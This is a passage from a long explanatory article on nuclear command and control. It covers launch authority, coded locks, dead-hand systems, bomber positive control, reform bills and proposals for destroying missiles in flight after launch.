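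Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska or an airborne command post can send the message if an attack destroys the Pentagon's command centre. This duplication makes an order harder for anyone to block, but it also gives people more chances to make mistakes. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Strategic Command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the command excludes this figure from its calculations of weapon reliability, so the chance that an order would succeed from end to end is unknown.

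The crews open a safe and compare the codes in the message with those on a sealed card. If the codes don't match, the crews have no valid order and the launch stops. If they do match, an ICBM crew enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the appointed time. The two-person rule forbids any arrangement that would let someone complete a critical step alone. At the launch centre that the National Park Service describes, the two switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take the firing key from a safe, and a launch reportedly requires four people.

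Published estimates of how long this takes disagree. For ICBMs, Blair recalled one to two minutes from his own drills in the 1970s, and Brown allows two minutes. Blair and colleagues give two to seven minutes. Much of the difference may come from what each author counts. In Blair's timeline, the ICBMs leave their silos over five minutes, so two minutes could be the time to the first launch and seven the time to the last.

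Submarines take about 15 minutes to launch according to Knight-Boyle, 15 to 20 according to Blair and colleagues, and 12 according to Brown. The submarine first has to rise to a depth of about 150 feet and start the gyroscopes that guide its missiles. It then fires one missile every 15 seconds, so a submarine carrying 20 would need nearly five minutes to fire them all.

A president also has only these minutes to cancel the order after sending it. The same crews would have to receive the cancellation and accept it as genuine while they were hurrying to carry out the order.

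### Votes to launch

The Minuteman III is the only American ICBM. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, with two officers in each centre. When both officers turn their keys together, it counts as one vote to launch. Launching the missiles takes two votes, and the second can come from another centre or from an airborne command post.

Michael Boldrick, who commanded a Minuteman crew in South Dakota from 1966 to 1970, described the system in *Defense*, an article published in Reason in the early 1990s. If a single crew went rogue and voted to launch, the other crews could send an inhibit command that countered the vote. If two crews conspired, nobody could stop them, because the second vote started the final countdown. The earliest design gave people even less control. John Rubel, a Pentagon research official at the time, recalled in his memoir *Doomsday Delayed* (2008) that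 it would have fired all 50 missiles of a squadron together, with no way to stop partway through.

Boldrick was describing the 1960s, and the inhibit command may have changed since then. The threshold is still two votes, according to both Knight-Boyle and Blair and colleagues.

A threshold this low protects well against one rogue crew but poorly against a mistaken order from the top. One officer can cancel a centre's vote by refusing to turn a key, but if the six officers in three centres all refused, the other two centres' votes would still launch the missiles. If four officers in four different centres refused, only one vote would remain, but the airborne command post could supply the second. If each of the five crews were as likely to refuse as to obey, at least two would still vote to launch about 81% of the time.

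A submarine crew has more power to refuse. If the launch really needs four particular people, any one of them could hold up every missile on board, at least until the captain found a replacement.

| Step | What could still halt the launch | What could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The president decides | The president's own change of mind | Objections from advisers or Congress |
| The president proves identity | A missing card or a wrong response | Doubts about the president's judgement |
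| The command centre writes the order | Senior officers who refuse an illegal order | A formal military veto, since none exists |
| The message travels | Broken links, or a cancellation that arrives in time | The loss of one command post |
| Crews authenticate the message | Codes that do not match | Crews' ignorance of the reason for the order |
| Crews unlock the weapons and turn keys | A wrong unlock code, refusals in nearly all of a squadron's centres, or one key refusal on a submarine | Refusals in up to three of a squadron's five centres |
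| The missile ignites | Nothing the owner controls | A cancellation from the president |

### The duty to refuse an illegal order

US military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. A nuclear strike is lawful only if it is necessary, it distinguishes military targets from civilians, and the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military aim. An officer who misjudges this and refuses a lawful order risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly the death penalty in wartime.

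General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle how he would have handled an unexpected launch order. He would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have told the president that he needed more information, without refusing the order. With no missiles on the way, there would be time for that conversation. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal.

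In practice, the duty to question whether a launch order is lawful falls on a handful of officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command. Launch crews cannot judge this because they know what they are to fire and when, but not why. Military lawyers have already reviewed the ready-made plans, and Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume an order from the proper authority to be legal.

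Kehler and Blair disagreed about whether the officers would refuse. Kehler thought it implausible, though not impossible, that they would simply comply with an illegal order. Blair thought an impulsive president could definitely succeed, especially by choosing a ready-made plan against a recognised adversary such as Russia, China or North Korea. The two were partly talking about different cases. A strike on a friendly country when there was no crisis would look wrong to everyone, but a prepared plan against a known enemy would look like the job the officers have trained for.

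An order is even harder to refuse in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million Americans. He considered it proportionate if planners could show it would have that effect. He worried much more about a president who behaves erratically in a war than about one who goes mad on an ordinary day.

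Officials have sometimes improvised their own safeguards. Near the end of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order from Nixon. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Milley asked officers to call him about any nuclear order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the authority to block the president, and officers could lawfully have ignored both. Officials who improvise can also raise the danger. In October 1973, a group of senior officials put US nuclear forces on high alert while Nixon slept. Blair, on duty in a Montana launch centre that night, took out his launch keys and waited for an order to fire.

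### Coded locks

By 1960 the United States had put large numbers of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly, with little more than American sentries to prevent misuse. So in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe. A thief or rogue officer who gets hold of a locked bomb cannot set it off. But the lock does not stop a bad order from the president, because the code comes with the order.

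Writers use "permissive action link" for two different locks on missiles. Blair and colleagues use it for a lock on the warhead, which technicians open before they fit the warhead to an ICBM or submarine missile. After that, the crew still needs a separate unlock code, which comes in the launch order. Boldrick's article in Reason also uses the term for this second lock, which it dates to the late 1970s. Before then, he wrote, crews knew that they could physically launch without authority. Blair claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years kept the codes on its Minuteman locks set to zeros, which would have made the locks useless. The Air Force has denied this.

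Many crews disliked the locks, which they took as an insult to their integrity. They also objected that entering the code used up time in which Soviet warheads might arrive, and that a single wrong digit would block a genuine order.

The Navy went without coded locks on its submarine missiles for much longer. Radio reaches a submerged boat poorly, and the boat has to be able to retaliate after an attack that may have destroyed the people and transmitters on land. A lock that needed a code from shore might have left it unable to fire. The Navy relied instead on the number of people who had to cooperate in a launch and on the difficulty of stealing a submarine. The Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to all its submarine missiles in 1997, according to Knight-Boyle. American submarine crews, like ICBM crews, now need codes from outside to launch.

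The locks give much less protection after a first strike. Blair and colleagues explain that for a small strike, the president can release a code that unlocks only certain missiles. But a president who is hurrying to a helicopter and unsure of being able to call again has good reasons to unlock more, since some missiles might fail or the enemy might escalate while the president is out of contact. The president could approve several back-up strikes in advance or release a universal code that unlocks everything. Commanders could then order further launches, and crews could carry them out, without hearing from the president again.

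If the president later wanted to end the war, those codes would still work. The National Security Agency would have to issue new ones, and someone would have to carry them to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes at a base often takes a full day, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port. A president trying to keep a war limited therefore could not restore the locks quickly.

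### When the leaders may be dead

Officers who need codes from their superiors cannot launch if all those superiors are dead. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*, host Jordan Schneider imagines an attack that kills the president, the vice president and most of the people next in line, and asks how far down the authority to launch should then go. A government can settle this beforehand by giving the authority to officers, building a machine that passes on the order, or leaving written instructions. Each choice puts ensuring that weapons can be launched when ordered ("always") ahead of preventing an unauthorised launch ("never").

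The United States delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to military officers. President Eisenhower first let air defence forces use them against incoming bombers in 1956, and by 1959 certain commanders could order nuclear use after a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Another standing order, in force until 1968, called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson changed it on the unanimous advice of his advisers.

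Blair wrote that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority in this way, and that one of his former superiors could have ordered an all-out attack. One such officer was always airborne in a command aircraft called Looking Glass. Blair says President Clinton ended the practice around 1993, while Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal delegation to 1992. By then, better communications and warning systems had made delegation less necessary. Blair added that the military kept the launch codes it had distributed under the old arrangement, so it was still physically able to launch after the permission lapsed.

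The Soviet Union feared a strike on its leadership even more, and built the dead-hand system Perimeter. Brown writes that Soviet leaders approved its development in 1974 and deployed it in 1985. Perimeter uses missiles that carry radio equipment instead of warheads and are kept in heavily protected silos. After a devastating attack, they would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to any surviving nuclear missiles.

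Accounts differ on who would launch those special missiles. Boldrick, writing soon after the first disclosures, believed they would launch automatically after a long break in communications and that their signal would bypass the silo crews. Brown calls the system semi-automatic. *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman's history and Brown's source, describes a few duty officers in a deep bunker making the final decision. They could act only if the leadership had already switched the system on, contact with the leadership had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Hoffman's version deserves more weight because he drew on people who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but nobody outside Russia can say with confidence whether those officers are still part of it.

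Some who know Perimeter defend it as stabilising. A Soviet leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the attack proved real. But a few officers cut off from everyone else, or perhaps only sensors, would have to tell a nuclear attack from some other disaster. The United States had a relay, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which also put a radio transmitter on a missile. According to Boldrick, people aboard a command aircraft had to launch it, and it could only pass the order to crews, who still had to turn their keys.

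Russia's arrangements for a launch while its leader is alive are also unclear. Plotters seized President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase during the attempted coup of 1991, and officials then reassured the West that a launch also needed codes from the defence minister. Boldrick worried that a second set of codes might mean either man could launch alone. Public accounts now usually describe three briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, but they don't establish whether the president needs one of the other two to launch, or what the military could do without a president.

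Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the captains of the country's four missile submarines, one of which is always at sea, with instructions in case an attack destroys the British government. A captain opens the letter only after concluding that this has happened. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using the captain's own judgement, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. British submarines have no lock that needs a code from London, so a captain whose crew cooperated could physically launch without orders.

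A letter with a clear instruction keeps the decision with an elected leader, but that leader has to decide without knowing who will attack, why, or what will be left to protect.

### Changing who decides

Most American reform proposals deal with a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts on both sides accept that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to consult Congress. Lack of time is a much weaker objection to consultation before a first strike, because the president chooses when to launch it.

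One approach is to require somebody else's consent. The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, which Representative Scott Peters introduced in 2025, would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that an order for a first strike is valid and legal. National security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that the defense secretary confirm that the order is valid and the attorney general confirm that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

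Knight-Boyle doubts that this would work. The president appoints both officials and would probably choose loyal ones. If they did resist, unelected people would be vetoing an elected commander-in-chief, which the courts might not allow. The officials could also be dead or out of reach in a crisis. Somebody would also have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether an attack was imminent enough for the exception to apply. Still, even an appointee who always signed would know about the order before the crews did, which would create a pause that the current procedure does not guarantee.

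The other approach is to limit first use. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require Congress to authorise a first strike. According to the text published by Markey's office (2025), a first strike without a declaration of war would violate the Constitution. Knight-Boyle replies that presidents routinely fight without a declaration, and that Congress may not be able to tell a commander-in-chief which weapons to use in a war already under way. No court has settled the question. Mulligan, in *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons?*, quotes William Rehnquist, later chief justice, calling war powers "the most difficult area of all of the Constitution".

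Dumbacher raises a diplomatic objection to limiting nuclear weapons to a single declared purpose. Allies without nuclear weapons want the United States to remain willing to use its own against an enemy that does those allies extreme damage. She still considers checks on a first strike a promising area for reform. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as the weapons exist, and sees that as a reason to eliminate them.

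The issue became more urgent in 2026, but the bills have not advanced. In April, after the United States attacked Iran, Peters (2026) argued in *Nuclear war shouldn’t come down to just one person* that his bill would prevent a reckless first strike without weakening the country's defences. On 30 October, Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026) reported an appeal from more than 200 organisations. Early in the year, the Common Dreams opinion article *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reported that the Markey-Lieu bill had 26 House and 7 Senate co-sponsors but that no committee had held a hearing on it.

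The annual defence bill, which often carries measures that could not pass alone, has also stalled. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House narrowly passed its version in July and that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's the same month in protest at the war. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

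## Why a bomber can be called back and a missile cannot

Every check on a missile launch comes before ignition, but a bomber crew can still abandon its mission hours after take-off. During the Cold War, the US Air Force built its alert force around that difference.

### Turning back by default

In the late 1950s Strategic Air Command expected about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Its crews learned to get bombers into the air within seven minutes of the alarm, according to Time's 1958 article *FAIL SAFE*. Some alarms were bound to be false, so the command needed a way to send the bombers up without starting a war.

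Its answer was *positive control*, the rule that a bomber sent towards its target turns back unless it receives a valid order to attack. The Air Force chief of staff explained the idea to the other service chiefs in 1958, in the *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, now available from the U.S. State Department. Before take-off, officers told each crew to fly to a set point on its route and go home from there if the "go" word had not arrived. President Eisenhower approved the system the same year, according to the National Security Archive.

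Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the steps for launching and recalling bombers. When unidentified objects appeared on radar, the commander near Omaha picked a prepared war plan, and alert crews took off from some or all of about 70 bases. Each mission had its own turn-back point. Usually the command would learn that the alarm was false and recall the bombers long before they reached that point. A crew that got there without further orders had to turn back. If an attack order came, the crew had to check it with base, test the message and its frequency for signs of a decoy, and wait for another order confirming it. The crew could arm its weapons only beyond the turn-back point.

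So a bomber crew that heard nothing over the radio turned back. The crew didn't need to know whether the cause was a false alarm, a broken transmitter, enemy jamming or the destruction of the headquarters.

In wartime, a bomber that didn't receive the "go" word would have turned back even though the president had ordered it to attack. In the Air Force's tests the word reached 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, five bombers in every hundred would have gone home, and more if an enemy could jam the radios. The chief of staff expected better equipment to bring the share reached close to 100%.

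Positive control also let the Air Force delegate the decision to take off. Because take-off did not commit the bombers to an attack, the chief of staff instructed the head of Strategic Air Command on 1 March 1958 to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency. The chief of staff wrote that if the alarm proved false, the launch would not have carried "the slightest risk".

Strategic Air Command began keeping some armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, and its official history (1991) counts more than 6,000 of these flights by 1961. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 spread radioactive debris and ended the programme. The flights could also look like an attack, because Soviet radar operators could not tell that the approaching crews had instructions to turn back. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Security Council about armed American bombers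 flying towards its borders (United Nations, *Complaint of the representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). The United States replied, according to Time, that no bomber had ever reached its turn-back point in an emergency alert. But the same article says that the United States had put alert crews in the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that Soviet radars would pick them up.

Positive control was a rule that crews had to follow, but no machinery enforced it. Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, wrote in his memoirs that the aircraft had no electronic interlock to prevent the crew from arming and dropping its bombs, and that the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity still amazed him (quoted in Burr, 2010).

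The rule also protected only against a mistaken take-off. Once a crew accepted an attack order, it was to carry on unless it received a message reversing the order. Commanders could reverse it at any time until the bombs fell, but only if their message got through. *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, starts from that weakness, with an attack order sent to bombers by accident. The Air Force made a film to reassure the public about its controls but never released it, and Burr found no record of why.

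Strategic Air Command took its bombers off daily alert on 28 September 1991. Because bombers have rarely been on alert in recent years, a president who wanted to use them as a recallable first step would need enough warning to get them ready.

### What happens when the signal fails

Engineers call a design *fail-safe* if its failure leaves it in a harmless state. Time's example was the "dead man's throttle" on American trains, a pedal or lever that the driver has to keep pressing. If the driver dies, the pressure comes off and the train makes an emergency stop. The designer assumes that the device will fail one day and chooses in advance what will happen, and for bombers the Air Force chose a return to base.

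A president's order to cancel an ICBM strike would have no effect after launch. The missile's guidance system measures its own motion and steers it along a path the crew selected before launch, without needing outside signals. According to a Reuters report quoted by O'Donnell, a US Army and Air Force veteran, the Minuteman III has no communication equipment because the United States fears that an enemy might interfere with it.

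In July 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. They wanted sensors that would confirm actual nuclear explosions. Bombers could take off on weaker evidence because they could be called back. The less reversible an action is, the better the evidence it needs, but missiles also left the least time to gather that evidence.

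Designers could give a missile the bomber's default by keeping its warhead inert unless a confirming order reached it in flight. But an enemy could then defeat the whole attack by jamming one signal, and the missile would be useless if a first strike destroyed its owner's transmitters. A destruct-after-launch system, with which a state could destroy its own missile in flight, has the opposite default. If no signal arrived, the warhead would continue to its target. It would give the owner another chance to stop the weapon, but it would not be fail-safe in the way positive control was.

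### The cost of turning a missile round

A bomber flying at 900 km/h (250 metres per second) turns by banking so that its wings push against the air. A ballistic missile has burned all its main fuel by the time it reaches about 7 km per second, 28 times the bomber's speed. Army Times' *Air Force tests unarmed nuclear missile in pre-dawn video* gives a similar figure for a Minuteman III test, more than 15,000 miles an hour (6.7 km per second). In space the missile has no air to push against, so it can change course only by burning more propellant to throw mass the other way.

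The rocket equation gives the amount:

mass ratio = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

The mass ratio is the mass before the engine burns divided by the mass after it, and e is about 2.718. If the exhaust leaves at 2.75 km per second, a reasonable figure for solid fuel, cancelling a speed of 7 km per second takes a mass ratio of e^2.545, or about 12.7. Each tonne to be stopped therefore needs 11.7 tonnes of propellant, not counting the extra engine and its casing, which would add more weight. The original rocket would have to bring all of that up to 7 km per second as well, so it would need to be nearly 13 times as heavy.

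Stopping the missile this way would only make it fall to the ground below. Turning it round would be easier at the top of its arc, where it moves most slowly, at about 5.5 km per second on an efficient 10,000 km path. Stopping it there would take a mass ratio of e^2, or 7.4. Sending it back along the same arc would take another 5.5 km per second, which would raise the mass ratio to e^4, or about 55. The warhead would then come down on the country that launched it, at the same speed it would have reached at its target.

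It is far easier to make the missile miss. A sideways push of 100 metres per second with 1,000 seconds left moves the point of impact by roughly

100 metres per second × 1,000 seconds = 100 km.

Gravity and the Earth's curvature change the exact distance but not its scale. The mass ratio is only 1.037, or about 37 kg of propellant per tonne.

| Manoeuvre | Change in speed (km/s) | Mass ratio | Propellant per tonne |
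| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift the impact by about 100 km, with 1,000 seconds left | 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.04 tonnes |
| Stop at the top of the arc | 5.5 | 7.4 | 6.4 tonnes |
| Stop just after the engines cut out | 7 | 12.7 | 11.7 tonnes |
| Reverse at the top of the arc and fly home | 11 | 54.6 | 53.6 tonnes |

The push has to come early. In a 30-minute flight, 1,000 seconds are left a little over 13 minutes after launch. With 100 seconds left, the same push would move the impact by only 10 km, which might still be inside the same city. Even a 100 km shift could move the impact from a remote silo to a town, so a sensible abort would also have to disarm or destroy the warhead.

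The manoeuvring stage on top of a Minuteman III has an engine that makes fine changes of speed and direction in the few minutes before it releases the re-entry vehicle. A small push from that engine could spoil the missile's aim, but the missile has no receiver to pick up such an order. After release, the re-entry vehicle would need its own thruster and receiver.

Physics rules out recalling a missile, but not aborting its flight. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Allen and Levin (2024) say that nuclear missiles lack an abort mechanism by deliberate choice of policy and design, for fear that an enemy might learn to send the abort signal. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, want that choice reversed. The Air Force's test programme supports the narrower point that the owner of a long-range missile can destroy it in flight.

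### How the Air Force destroys its test missiles

The Air Force regularly takes Minuteman IIIs from its working fleet of about 400 and fires them, unarmed, from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. For a test in November 2025, crews replaced the warhead with instruments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests* (2025). The missile flies over open ocean, but a steering fault could send it elsewhere, so the crews also install a system to destroy it in flight.

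In *576th FLTS missile handling team prepares ICBM boosters, destruct packages for test*, an Air Force article, Grever describes how a team prepares a missile for a test. The team brings the missile in from an operational base and removes the raceway, a covered channel for cables along its side. The team then installs the destruct package, a set of explosives that includes long, narrow "linear charges", and checks the wiring. Preparing the booster and the destruct package takes about ten days.

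During the flight, an officer follows the missile on a screen that shows its track against its planned path and the zones it must not enter, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system’s integration*. The officer is traditionally called the range safety officer, or at Vandenberg the mission flight control officer. If the missile goes outside these limits, the officer sends one command to arm the explosive charges on board and another to fire them. The missile's receiver responds only to correctly coded signals. The explosion breaks open the motor and scatters the propellant, which stops the thrust, and the pieces fall into the sea.

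The same method protects people from space rockets at Cape Canaveral, where the safety officer would turn a key, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. The job required someone who would not hesitate. Before a launch, space shuttle astronauts used to show the safety officers photographs of their children. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, an officer destroyed its two loose boosters by remote control. Frankel adds that in the third test of the Trident II, the missile on American submarines, the officer came within seconds of destroying the missile.

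The Air Force used the system on 1 November 2023, when something went wrong during a Minuteman III test flight from Vandenberg. In *MINUTEMAN III TEST PROVIDES VITAL DATA BEFORE TERMINATION*, the range unit, Space Launch Delta 30, said it had "safely terminated" the missile over the Pacific at 12:06 a.m. The statement announced an investigation but did not give the cause. Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023) said the missile was "intentionally destroyed". The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch* notes that another test ended the same way in 2018.

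No later case appears to have become public. The Air Force mentioned no termination when it announced its test on 17 November 2026, and it put the total so far at more than 300 Minuteman III test launches, according to Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026).

These tests show that the receiver and the explosives work, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a government could stop a missile launched by mistake. On a test day, the officer knows the launch time, has the planned path on a screen and is watching for problems. After a mistaken launch, somebody would first have to discover the mistake, and the engines burn for only three to five minutes. Explosives on the rocket motor are of no use once the re-entry vehicle has separated from it.

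### Leaving the destruct decision to a computer

Newer rockets carry an *autonomous flight safety system*. An onboard computer compares the rocket's position with programmed limits and fires the charges if the rocket crosses them. The Air Force has calculated that a human officer takes about three and a half seconds longer, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. A missile at full speed covers nearly 25 km in that time. Because the computer is quicker, it can wait a little before it acts, so a rocket that is only briefly off course may have time to recover.

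The Navy would like the same for its submarine missile tests, though the headline wrongly implies that it wants this for armed missiles. This is harder to do because a submarine launches from a different place each time, the missile cannot receive satellite navigation signals until it breaks the surface, and an adversary might jam or fake those signals.

With the computer on board, the officer can no longer intervene. A safety chief explains in Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* that the ground transmitters cannot end these flights. That is acceptable on a test range, where the danger is a rocket going off course, but the onboard computer would not help after a mistaken nuclear launch. A missile fired because of a false alarm would probably fly exactly as programmed, so a computer that checks only its path would detect no fault. Stopping it would take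 a radio link and a person who knew the order was a mistake.

The Space Force wants to phase out the older method, human-commanded destruction. Defense Daily (2020) reported on a memorandum in which General John Raymond, soon to be the service's first chief, promised range support for it in existing test programmes only until 1 October 2030. Programmes that still want to use it after that date will have to provide the support themselves.

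### What armed missiles lack

The best evidence that armed Minuteman IIIs carry no destruct package is indirect. If a team at Vandenberg has to install the explosives on a missile that has just come from an operational base, the missile didn't have them in its silo. Grever doesn't say this outright because the article is about test preparation, but the account comes from the people who do that work.

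Allen and Levin quote the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Strategic Air Command refused to put command-destruct equipment on its operational missiles. They also write that strategic weapons, unlike civilian rockets, are "deliberately and completely isolated" from radio, and that Frankel's 1990 finding still held in 2024. Together with von Hippel's statement about American warheads, this makes a strong case that American missiles carry no command-destruct device. A secret one is conceivable, but the many technicians who have handled the missiles over six decades would have to have missed it.

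All of this concerns American weapons. Nobody has shown that Russian or Chinese missiles have such a device, but much less is public about them, so the possibility can't be ruled out.

### Weapons that travel for hours

A nuclear cruise missile cannot be stopped after launch, but the rocket equation doesn't explain why. It can turn like an aircraft during its hours in the air, and although it cannot land, it could fly out to sea and crash.

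A cruise missile already contains a computer that controls its path. Frankel worked out that a stop order could make this computer disarm the warhead, turn the missile towards an ocean or the North Pole, and climb to where the other side's radars could follow it. A radio beacon could announce the change of course. Frankel thought that this would take much less redesign than changing a re-entry vehicle and would shorten the missile's range only slightly. Some conventional missiles already accept an order to abort.

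A cruise missile gives off too little heat for warning satellites to detect, so its owner needs another way to learn of a launch. Frankel suggested a small transmitter that would report each launch to the owner by satellite, after a delay long enough to avoid giving away the position of the ship or aircraft that fired it. Allen and Levin still list cruise missiles among the weapons that nobody can recall or deactivate.

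Russia has developed two weapons that could travel for longer still. Burevestnik is a nuclear-armed cruise missile powered by a small reactor. In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told President Putin that one had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours. That is roughly 930 km/h, about the speed of an airliner. A few days after Gerasimov's report, Putin announced a test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone that resembles a giant torpedo. At an assumed 100 km/h, it would need just over four days to travel 10,000 km.

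A government could change its mind long before a Burevestnik or Poseidon reached its target. Russian officials have talked about the weapons' range and about getting past missile defences, but no public account establishes whether an armed one can receive a cancellation on the way. Tests wouldn't settle the question, because a test weapon may carry radio equipment that the armed version lacks, as test Minuteman IIIs do.

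Burevestnik flies, so a satellite could in principle send it orders by radio. Poseidon is harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. Even the very low frequencies that navies use for submarines penetrate only some tens of metres, and reports put Poseidon's operating depth at hundreds of metres or more. To receive orders, it would have to rise, trail an antenna near the surface, or pick up sound signals from a transmitter in the water.

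The drone's designers could have programmed it to stop at a set point and go on only if it received an attack order, as the bombers of 1958 did. They could also have programmed it to continue unless told to stop, or given it no receiver at all. Russia has not said what the drone does when it receives no signal, which will be routine for a weapon that spends days out of contact.

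## Proposals for destroying one's own missile in flight

Nuclear missiles have no receiver for an order cancelling the launch because their owners chose not to include one. A few people have spent decades arguing for adding one. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a full design in 1990 for a system to destroy missiles after launch. He called it a "destructive action link", after the permissive action links that lock a weapon before launch.

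Frankel criticised governments for spending very little on ways to undo a launch compared with what they spent on making sure that launches would work. He thought an unauthorised launch during the Cold War may have been about as likely as an authorised one, but he gave no data for this, and nobody has a good way to measure either probability. The US military did take the danger seriously enough to have a procedure for parking a truck on a silo lid. According to War on the Rocks, security forces hurried to do this on 10 January 1984, after a computer fault made a Minuteman III with three warheads signal that it was starting its own launch sequence. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real risk.

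### From detection to destruction

Under Frankel's design, the owner would detect the launch, report it to a control centre, decide whether to abort, send a destruct code to the missile, and tell the target state what was happening.

Ballistic missile launches are fairly easy to detect. Radar at the missile field, sensors near each silo or circuits in the launch centre could report an ICBM launch. The satellites that watch for foreign launches can also detect American ones, and Frankel believed that news of a Soviet launch reached US command centres in under a minute. Satellites or radars on other ships could detect a missile launched from a submarine.

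Sensors can't show the control centre whether anybody ordered the launch. Frankel argued that only people with the authority to launch can define an unauthorised launch, so he proposed giving them the authority to destroy as well. If a president passed launch authority down to a commander in a crisis, destruct authority would have to pass to the same level. Otherwise an officer elsewhere could destroy a missile that the commander was authorised to launch. At any level without launch authority, different people would have to handle launching and destroying, because a rogue crew that controlled both could fire a missile and then choose not to destroy it.

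A missile is simplest to destroy during the boost phase. Test missiles already carry suitable explosives, and a short-range radio signal would set them off. The missile might be destroyed before the target's radars could see it. But Frankel thought that detecting a launch, checking whether it was legitimate and ordering the destruction could easily take longer than the engines burn. So he planned for midcourse, when the owner has more time. By then the re-entry vehicles have separated from the rocket, so each would need its own receiver and destruct device.

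The chance to destroy the weapon ends shortly before impact, because a layer of hot, electrically charged gas forms around a re-entry vehicle as it falls through the atmosphere and blocks radio signals. Allen and Levin calculate that a signal could get through again only in the last few seconds.

A signal that disarmed the warhead would be the cheapest method, but Frankel ruled out relying on it alone. The target state would still see a re-entry vehicle falling towards it, with only its adversary's word that the warhead was harmless, and might fire back before the vehicle landed. Frankel therefore wanted the destruction to be visible to outside observers.

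One way is to blow up the re-entry vehicle with conventional explosives, either an added charge or those already inside the warhead. The target's radars could see the vehicle break apart. Frankel admitted that a dishonest owner might stage an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course.

The other way is to set off the warhead itself at very low power, preferably near the top of its arc, where it would do the least harm on Earth. A deliberately uneven detonation could keep the power low, as could closing the valve that feeds in tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Satellites would detect the X-rays, confirming that the weapon was gone. This is much harder to fake, but a frightened government would have to be reassured by a nuclear explosion in space. The explosion would also break the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear explosions there.

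Whichever method it chose, the owner would also have to tell the target state the missile's position, time and path, so that the target knew where to look. Frankel wanted the control centre to have its own equivalent of the Washington–Moscow hotline for this.

### A twelve-watt transmitter

The radio frequencies involved travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved, so the signal would normally have to go through a satellite. Frankel calculated how powerful the transmitter would need to be on a geosynchronous satellite, which orbits 42,000 km from the Earth's centre and keeps pace with its rotation. Two or three such satellites would cover most missile paths.

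Heat in a receiver's own components produces random noise, and the signal has to stand out from it. The formula is

noise power = k × T × B

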